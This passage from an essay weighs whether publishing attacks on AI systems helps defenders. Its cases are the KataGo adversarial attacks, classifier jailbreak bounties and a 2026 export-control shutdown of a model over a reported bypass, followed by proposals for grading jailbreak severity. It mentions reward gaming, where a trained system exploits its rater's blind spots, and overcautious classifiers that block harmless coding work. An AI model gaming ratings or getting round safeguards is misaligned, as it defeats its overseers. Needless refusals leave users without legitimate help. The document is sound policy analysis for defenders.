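Each of these settings is strong enough to match or beat top human players. In the third row, the attacker doesn't use rings but gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops KataGo from capturing a stone in return. Training that attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

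The vision transformer's losses count against the first part of Wu's explanation but not the second, because the new program also learned by playing itself and would have seen few rings. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself has no reason to explore positions that neither side would choose.

The nine-round defence is the closest that work on games has come to the min-max formula. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But at a moderate search setting, it lost most games to a separately trained attacker that had used less than 5% as much computing. To a human, the new attacker's rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with. The program had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

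The program's 4% loss rate with deeper search is more encouraging, but it is only a lower limit, because a better attacker might win more often. Finding attackers was also the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing as the retraining. Tseng and colleagues think that finding varied attacks with less computing might eventually let defenders catch up, but that attackers have the advantage for now.

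The Go results show that defenders can block a particular released attack easily and almost completely, but get much less protection against a reader who uses the method to train a new attacker. Authors tend to treat these two benefits as one, but the difference matters when deciding what to publish. Releasing only the finished attacker would have given KataGo's developers most of what their retraining could use, while the general method was more useful to attackers.

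Publishing the ring attack still helped in ways that a private letter to Wu could not have. Once the attack was known, players online found other ring shapes that fooled KataGo, and Wu added those to the training as well. Outsiders also confirmed the weakness in programs whose makers had taken no part in the research. This was possible because thousands of people play Go for pleasure and could experiment without hurting anybody.

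### A safeguard that attacks improved

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a more hopeful case. They are separate filters that check what a user asks a chatbot and what it answers. In the company's automated tests, the filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, none of the 183 participants found one. But the version they attacked refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more usable version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic than an unfiltered model and added about 24% to running costs. It opened that version to the public in February 2025, and within a week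 four people had got past all eight levels of the challenge.

The filters made jailbreaks much rarer and more laborious but didn't end them, which is about what adversarial training achieved for photographs. Published attacks contributed, because Anthropic wrote some of its training examples in the style of known jailbreaks. So did the bounty, whose participants reported their findings to the company rather than the public. A developer that can pay for attacks can therefore get much of the benefit in private. Smaller developers, who can't afford 3,000 hours of expert effort, depend more on published attacks.

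### Jailbreak papers that teach defenders little

Even if some published attacks lead to better safeguards, the next one may not. Javier Rando, one of the four researchers who attacked Glaze, argues this in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts. He says early jailbreak papers showed that safety training could fail and how, but many later ones only find slightly more effective ways to exploit a well-known weakness, such as a model's readiness to play a role. He compares this to the contests in which image researchers competed for another fraction of a per cent of accuracy.

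Rando's best evidence is that researchers testing a new defence still use the gradient method that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023, rather than its many successors with marginally higher scores. If even specialists ignore the newer attacks, developers have probably gained little from them. He sees as little value in papers that slightly change a patched attack and show that it works again, since everyone already expects such a patch to leave the underlying weakness in place. He still sees value in papers that break a defence claimed to be robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or examine a new kind of system, such as agents.

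Rando records three replies from colleagues. The first is that people judge the importance of their own work badly, so reviewers should do more of the sorting. He agrees, but thinks it still helps to ask the question at the start of a project. The second is that minor papers train newcomers and build a community that may produce breakthroughs. He largely accepts this, but answers that newcomers could learn on more promising problems. The third is that systems are getting harder to attack. He agrees, but credits much of the improvement to closed products with many hidden layers of protection, and points out that people have still broken every system in some way.

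His advice is about what to study, but it complicates the decision to publish. Defenders learn the most from papers that reveal a new kind of weakness, but those papers also show attackers what they were least likely to find on their own. A paper that shows how to raise a known jailbreak's success rate by five points does little for either side. Researchers can therefore defend publishing minor papers on the grounds that they do little harm, but not on the grounds that defenders need them.

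Rando and colleagues explain why attacks on chatbots are harder to turn into robustness. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to a photograph produces the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the chatbot's answer is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model to judge that. This judge makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it. A developer could also build the same judge into the product and block every answer it flagged, and the product would then get a perfect score on the test however many harmful answers the judge missed.

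The inner search of adversarial training is also harder for text. Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so gradients guide the search poorly. In early 2025 people were still better than programs at finding the worst prompts, so developers had to train mostly on known attacks. AI agents have since designed stronger automatic methods, though the ones in the *Claudini* experiments need the target's weights. Companies also change their products without announcing it, so an outsider who repeats an attack six months later and sees it fail cannot tell whether the model has become robust or the company has blocked that one attack.

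Rando and colleagues also answer some objections to their pessimism. One is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying photographs, because certain answers are unacceptable in any context. They reply that a person can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. Another is that layers of imperfect protection may be enough. They accept that such layers protect users, but worry that complicated, closed systems keep outsiders from finding the remaining flaws. This second disagreement is partly about goals. A company may be satisfied if its safeguards stop 95% of attempts, which is a good result when the harm comes from thousands of petty frauds but little reassurance when one success could be catastrophic.

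### Whether anybody makes the repair

Publishing an attack makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it. There is good evidence that disclosure makes vendors of ordinary software act sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and another database to study when companies released patches. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of a patch had been 1% a day, it would rise to about 2.5%, and the typical wait would fall from 69 days to 27.

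This supports the claim that publicity puts pressure on developers, but the companies in the study knew how to write a patch. Pressure can speed up a repair that a developer already knows how to make, but it wouldn't help KataGo's creator, Wu, work out how to teach a network about rings. He had also started on the problem within weeks, without any deadline.

Pressure also works less well when too many flaws arrive at once. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the software flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, about 22 for every one fixed. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet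 show. Even so, fixing flaws had clearly become slower than finding them.

When people find flaws faster than developers can repair them, each new discovery adds to the backlog and may delay the repair of a more serious flaw. This could also happen with learned systems, since agents can now produce attacks faster than anyone can retrain a large model. An overloaded developer may benefit most from a paper showing that twenty known attacks have a common cause, because a single repair could then address all of them.

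### When robustness protects the wrong people

Making a system robust often makes people safer. A car that reads road signs correctly despite stickers, for example, is less likely to crash. Robustness can matter even without a human attacker. Gleave, McLean and colleagues point out that developers often train one AI system on ratings from another. If the system giving the ratings has a blind spot, the one in training can learn to exploit it and get high ratings without doing the task.

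People may respond to a safer system by relying on it more, which can undo some of the gain. Suppose a bank's face-recognition gate lets one impostor in ten through, so the bank uses it on only one door. After an improvement, only one in fifty gets through, and the bank installs the gate on twenty doors. If an impostor tries each door once a week, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.1 a week to 0.4. The bank could avoid this by keeping its guards, but it may have bought the gates to save money on guards.

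In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) make the more basic objection that security researchers call the person who fools a system the attacker and its owner the defender, as though the owner were always in the right. When the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme in 2019 to make machine learning safe and impossible to deceive, it did not specify whom the systems should be safe from. If a government uses face recognition to identify peaceful protesters, the attacker may be one of the protesters, and a more robust system makes it easier to arrest them.

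They give examples of attacks that could protect people:

- Altering a picture slightly can stop software from recognising the faces in it, so a photographer can publish scenes from a protest without exposing those who took part.
- Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, can show someone that a company used their photograph and may help them bring a case.
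- Extracting information from a lender's model may be one of the few ways for an outsider to find out whether it takes account of race or sex.

Glaze, which artists use against style mimicry, is also a protective attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes a field of such work and criticizes most research on attacks for giving it little attention.

Albert and colleagues also warn that a contest between protesters and a state may leave surveillance worse than before. In their scenario, protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises covered faces. When protesters wear clothing with adversarial patterns, the state uses a published toolkit to make its software resist them. When they put on adversarial glasses, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead. The scenario is invented, but the researchers base its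 steps on existing techniques, and it illustrates how governments can use published robustness research as easily as banks can.

However, anyone who knows about a weakness can exploit it. Albert and colleagues concede that the software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. A developer who leaves a flaw in place for protesters also leaves it for burglars, stalkers and hostile spies. Researchers cannot restrict a published method to good causes either. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* limits its proposed field to work that introduces no new kinds of harm. An author can meet that condition when designing a tool, but it does not bind the people who read the paper.

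The reply is convincing for a system that most people want to work, such as the lock on a phone or the gate at a bank. It is much less convincing for a system used mainly for repression, because the people who evade it may do far less damage than its owner does. Albert and colleagues' proposals are mostly about customers, and they do not ask researchers to stop working on defences. They say companies that sell such systems should check how buyers will use them, turn away governments with poor human-rights records, and refuse to harden a system where that would endanger people's rights. They admit that such voluntary rules have done little to restrain the spyware trade. The proposals also cannot restrain a government that downloads a published defence and builds the system itself.

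Publishing a protective attack has a further drawback, because the state can usually adapt faster than protesters can. The state may only need to retrain its software, while protesters have to hear about the new method, obtain the new glasses and persuade everyone in the crowd to wear them. The state can also keep its recordings, so someone whose glasses defeated the cameras in March may be identifiable from the same footage in June, after the state has read the paper and updated its system.

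## Who judges how serious an attack is

Advocates of publication, restraint and coordinated disclosure all assume somebody can tell a dangerous attack from a trivial one. A researcher who overrates an attack may withhold knowledge that defenders need, and one who underrates it may help criminals. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed so much about how serious a jailbreak was that Claude Fable 5, then the most capable AI model on the market, went offline for more than two weeks.

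### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. These included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, like the company's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme.

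Researchers at Amazon then found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached US officials. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Simon Willison, a software developer who had set up a script to watch for the cutoff, recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m.

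CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

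### What each side said about the bypass

The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, also said that Anthropic had left a real bypass unfixed. There is a reasonable case for acting before a careful analysis, because Anthropic itself thought the model's full abilities too dangerous for general release, and if the bypass exposed them, attackers could have used them while the analysis was under way. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, so it is hard to tell how much the officials knew.

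Anthropic said in the same statement that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. It then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

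The company also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear and public rules.

The treatment of other models gives this objection some force. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and no export-control order followed. Officials may have had good reason to worry more about Fable 5, which is built on a model better at breaking into computers, but developers had no agreed standard they could have used to predict that the two would be treated differently.

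Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report because Anthropic sent it to her privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had tested the models on code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She said that they had needed several manual steps to get their results, and that the successful requests were ones defenders make every day, to repair code and check that the repair works. She concluded that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

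Moussouris was partly right. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but it admits that the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was exactly what she had warned about. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many more harmless requests the classifier stops, so it is unclear how much it hinders defenders.

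Moussouris and other security professionals also signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued these models highly, but it adds nothing to what is known about the bypass because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not read the report. She had read it, so her assessment is better evidence about the bypass, although Anthropic chose her as a reader.

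### The comparison with 2013

Moussouris compared the order to a mistake in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they accidentally covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. As first written, the controls would have required export licences for sharing urgent information about flaws. Moussouris was among the US experts who spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

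In these cases, governments and treaty members tried to control a technology by deciding who could receive it, although the danger lay in what people did with it. Defenders and intruders need many of the same tools, so restricting them affects both groups, and intruders are less likely to obey the restriction.

The Wassenaar wording threatened disclosure directly, since a researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company. The 2026 order restricted access to two models but left researchers free to report jailbreaks. Any effect on disclosure was indirect and would have come from people knowing what a report could lead to.

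### How a bypass can be real but harmless

The bypass could have been real, as the government said, and still harmless, as Anthropic said. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier rates each request's danger from 0 to 100. Harmful requests rate above 80, but the developer blocks everything above 50 to be safe. A jailbreak that lowers ratings by 15 points lets through a request rated 60, but the classifier still blocks one rated 90, which drops only to 75. A jailbreak that lowers ratings by 45 points lets both through.

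Someone who has only seen the request rated 60 succeed can't tell which jailbreak was used. The Amazon report posed the same problem. Anthropic showed that other models could find the flaws described in the report, which is strong evidence that those answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but *Redeploying Fable 5* does not describe a test on harder targets. Someone with access to both models could run one by collecting flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then checking whether the bypass gets Fable 5 to find them too.

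The government had specialists who could have judged how serious the attack was. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the department's order, and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

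When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Soon afterwards, it published a draft under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The scores given below for the Amazon bypass are estimates from the published accounts.

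| Axis | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results that significantly speed up experts and could do severe harm | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | The technique works on many tasks or targets | Probably above zero, because it worked on more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique needs little skill and few attempts | Uncertain: the requests were ordinary, but Moussouris reports several manual steps |
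| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | Uncertain: the report was confidential, but other people might easily have made similar requests |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain goes in the lowest category, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline belongs there. That result depends on Anthropic's choice of comparison models and on tests it ran itself. The grader may raise a final level, for example when a jailbreak has no near-term fix, but may not lower it. This prevents a developer from lowering the level afterwards, but not from scoring capability gain too low at the start.

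Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic's scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws. Spring and colleagues tried CVSS on the general weakness of neural networks and got the maximum score. Anthropic's scale is less prone to such exaggeration because it starts from what an attacker gains over the tools he already has.

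That comparison changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because any scanner detects Log4Shell.

The baseline rose again in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model can build complete software exploits by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. A jailbreak that gave a Fable 5 user no more than GLM-5.3 already offers would now score little or nothing for capability gain.

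Measuring what attackers gain is sensible, but it lets developers excuse their own flaws by pointing to each other's. Suppose five closed models can each be jailbroken into helping with the same attack. Each developer can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing while the other four work. All five jailbreaks then score zero, and no developer has much reason to hurry with a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe criticised similar reasoning by researchers who published an attack because somebody else would.

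A stricter baseline would count only tools that nobody can withdraw or repair, such as open weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's figure might well still be zero, since Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws and US officials could not have recalled it.

Publication affects the score too. A technique can score zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, then receive the maximum once it is public. The higher score fairly describes the immediate danger, but it leaves out what defenders learn from the publication. It could also let a developer blame a researcher for severity that came mostly from the flaw itself.

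The proposal is not yet a settled standard. On November 10 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Developers therefore seem to be converging on what to measure, though they have made less progress on who should do the measuring.

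### Who should do the grading

In August 2026 developers were still grading jailbreaks of their own models, usually by private rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that this encourages developers to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers, and says that even with his contacts, developers dispute how serious a finding is and decide for themselves when to act. Researchers are tempted to overstate severity, since a more serious finding brings more attention and perhaps a larger bounty.

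Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade every report by the same rules and tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at once. In July 2026, a coalition of university researchers took a step towards this by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process for software flaws but still relies on developers to respond.

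FAR.AI has also tried a measure that leaves less room for opinion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is easier to compare than a severity score, but it measures only how hard the safeguards are to break, not how much an attacker gains by breaking them.

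CNAS would have the government judge how serious an attack is. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and grade it. The grade would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. The agencies would then decide when the public could learn of it.

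A standing office of this kind could have compared Fable 5 with other models before anyone issued an order, and it would have had less reason than Anthropic to want a low score. Giving the office control over publication is riskier. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it might want to use an unrepaired jailbreak itself, and a government can delay an embarrassing disclosure as easily as a company can.

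Public rules would make such delays easier to challenge. But *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier AI and chose not to publish it.

For now, the government hears about many jailbreaks from developers. Steptoe, a law firm, says that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic also promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and give government testers earlier access to its most capable models. Officials will therefore learn of problems sooner, but often along with the developer's assessment of how serious they are. Earlier access should help officials make their own assessments.

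### What fear of a shutdown does to reporting

A developer that has seen a rival's model go offline may decide that it would rather not receive reports. Whether that would protect it depends on what researchers do instead. Suppose that people find 20 jailbreaks of its model in a year and report all of them to the developer, and that each has a 1% chance of leading to a shutdown. The chance of at least one shutdown is

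1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the developer refuses reports, researchers may take their findings to officials or the public. Should that raise the risk from each jailbreak to 5%, the yearly chance becomes

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The numbers are invented, but they show that refusing reports protects a developer only if researchers then keep quiet.

The effect also depends on why the government acted in June. If it acted because Anthropic had left a known bypass unfixed, developers have a reason to welcome reports and fix problems quickly, and perhaps to block too much. If it acted merely because a narrow bypass existed, every report puts the developer's model at risk, and developers are safer not knowing about bypasses. Officials could encourage reporting by saying publicly that a developer that responds promptly to a minor jailbreak will not lose its model.

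The clearest change so far is towards openness, but only at one company and for one kind of risk. Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons still forbids participants from disclosing flaws, even repaired ones, without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. They are inferring this, but it is plausible because Anthropic launched the new channel in the announcement of Fable 5's return.

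There is little sign yet that the shutdown made other developers less welcoming, partly because several were unwelcoming already. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025, eight months before the shutdown, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Moussouris says every US developer now feels pressure to install oversensitive safeguards, but she offers no evidence about companies other than Anthropic.

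Companies that find jailbreaks in other companies' models may become more cautious too. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude, so the order that followed its researchers' report also took a product away from Amazon's customers. Next time, a company in that position might tell only the developer. This is conjecture, and Amazon has since helped draft the severity scale.

The best-known sign of caution among independent researchers comes from a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its launch in June, and that Anthropic disputed that his examples showed a real jailbreak. In July he claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the political climate.

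The shutdown may have made him more careful, but one person's stated reason is weak evidence. A universal jailbreak is also more dangerous to release than a narrow one, so he might have withheld it anyway. Withholding it from the public keeps it from attackers who would have copied it, but the developer can fix the flaw only if he reports it privately or somebody else finds it. Until he shows the jailbreak to someone who can test it, nobody else can judge how serious it is or whether it works.
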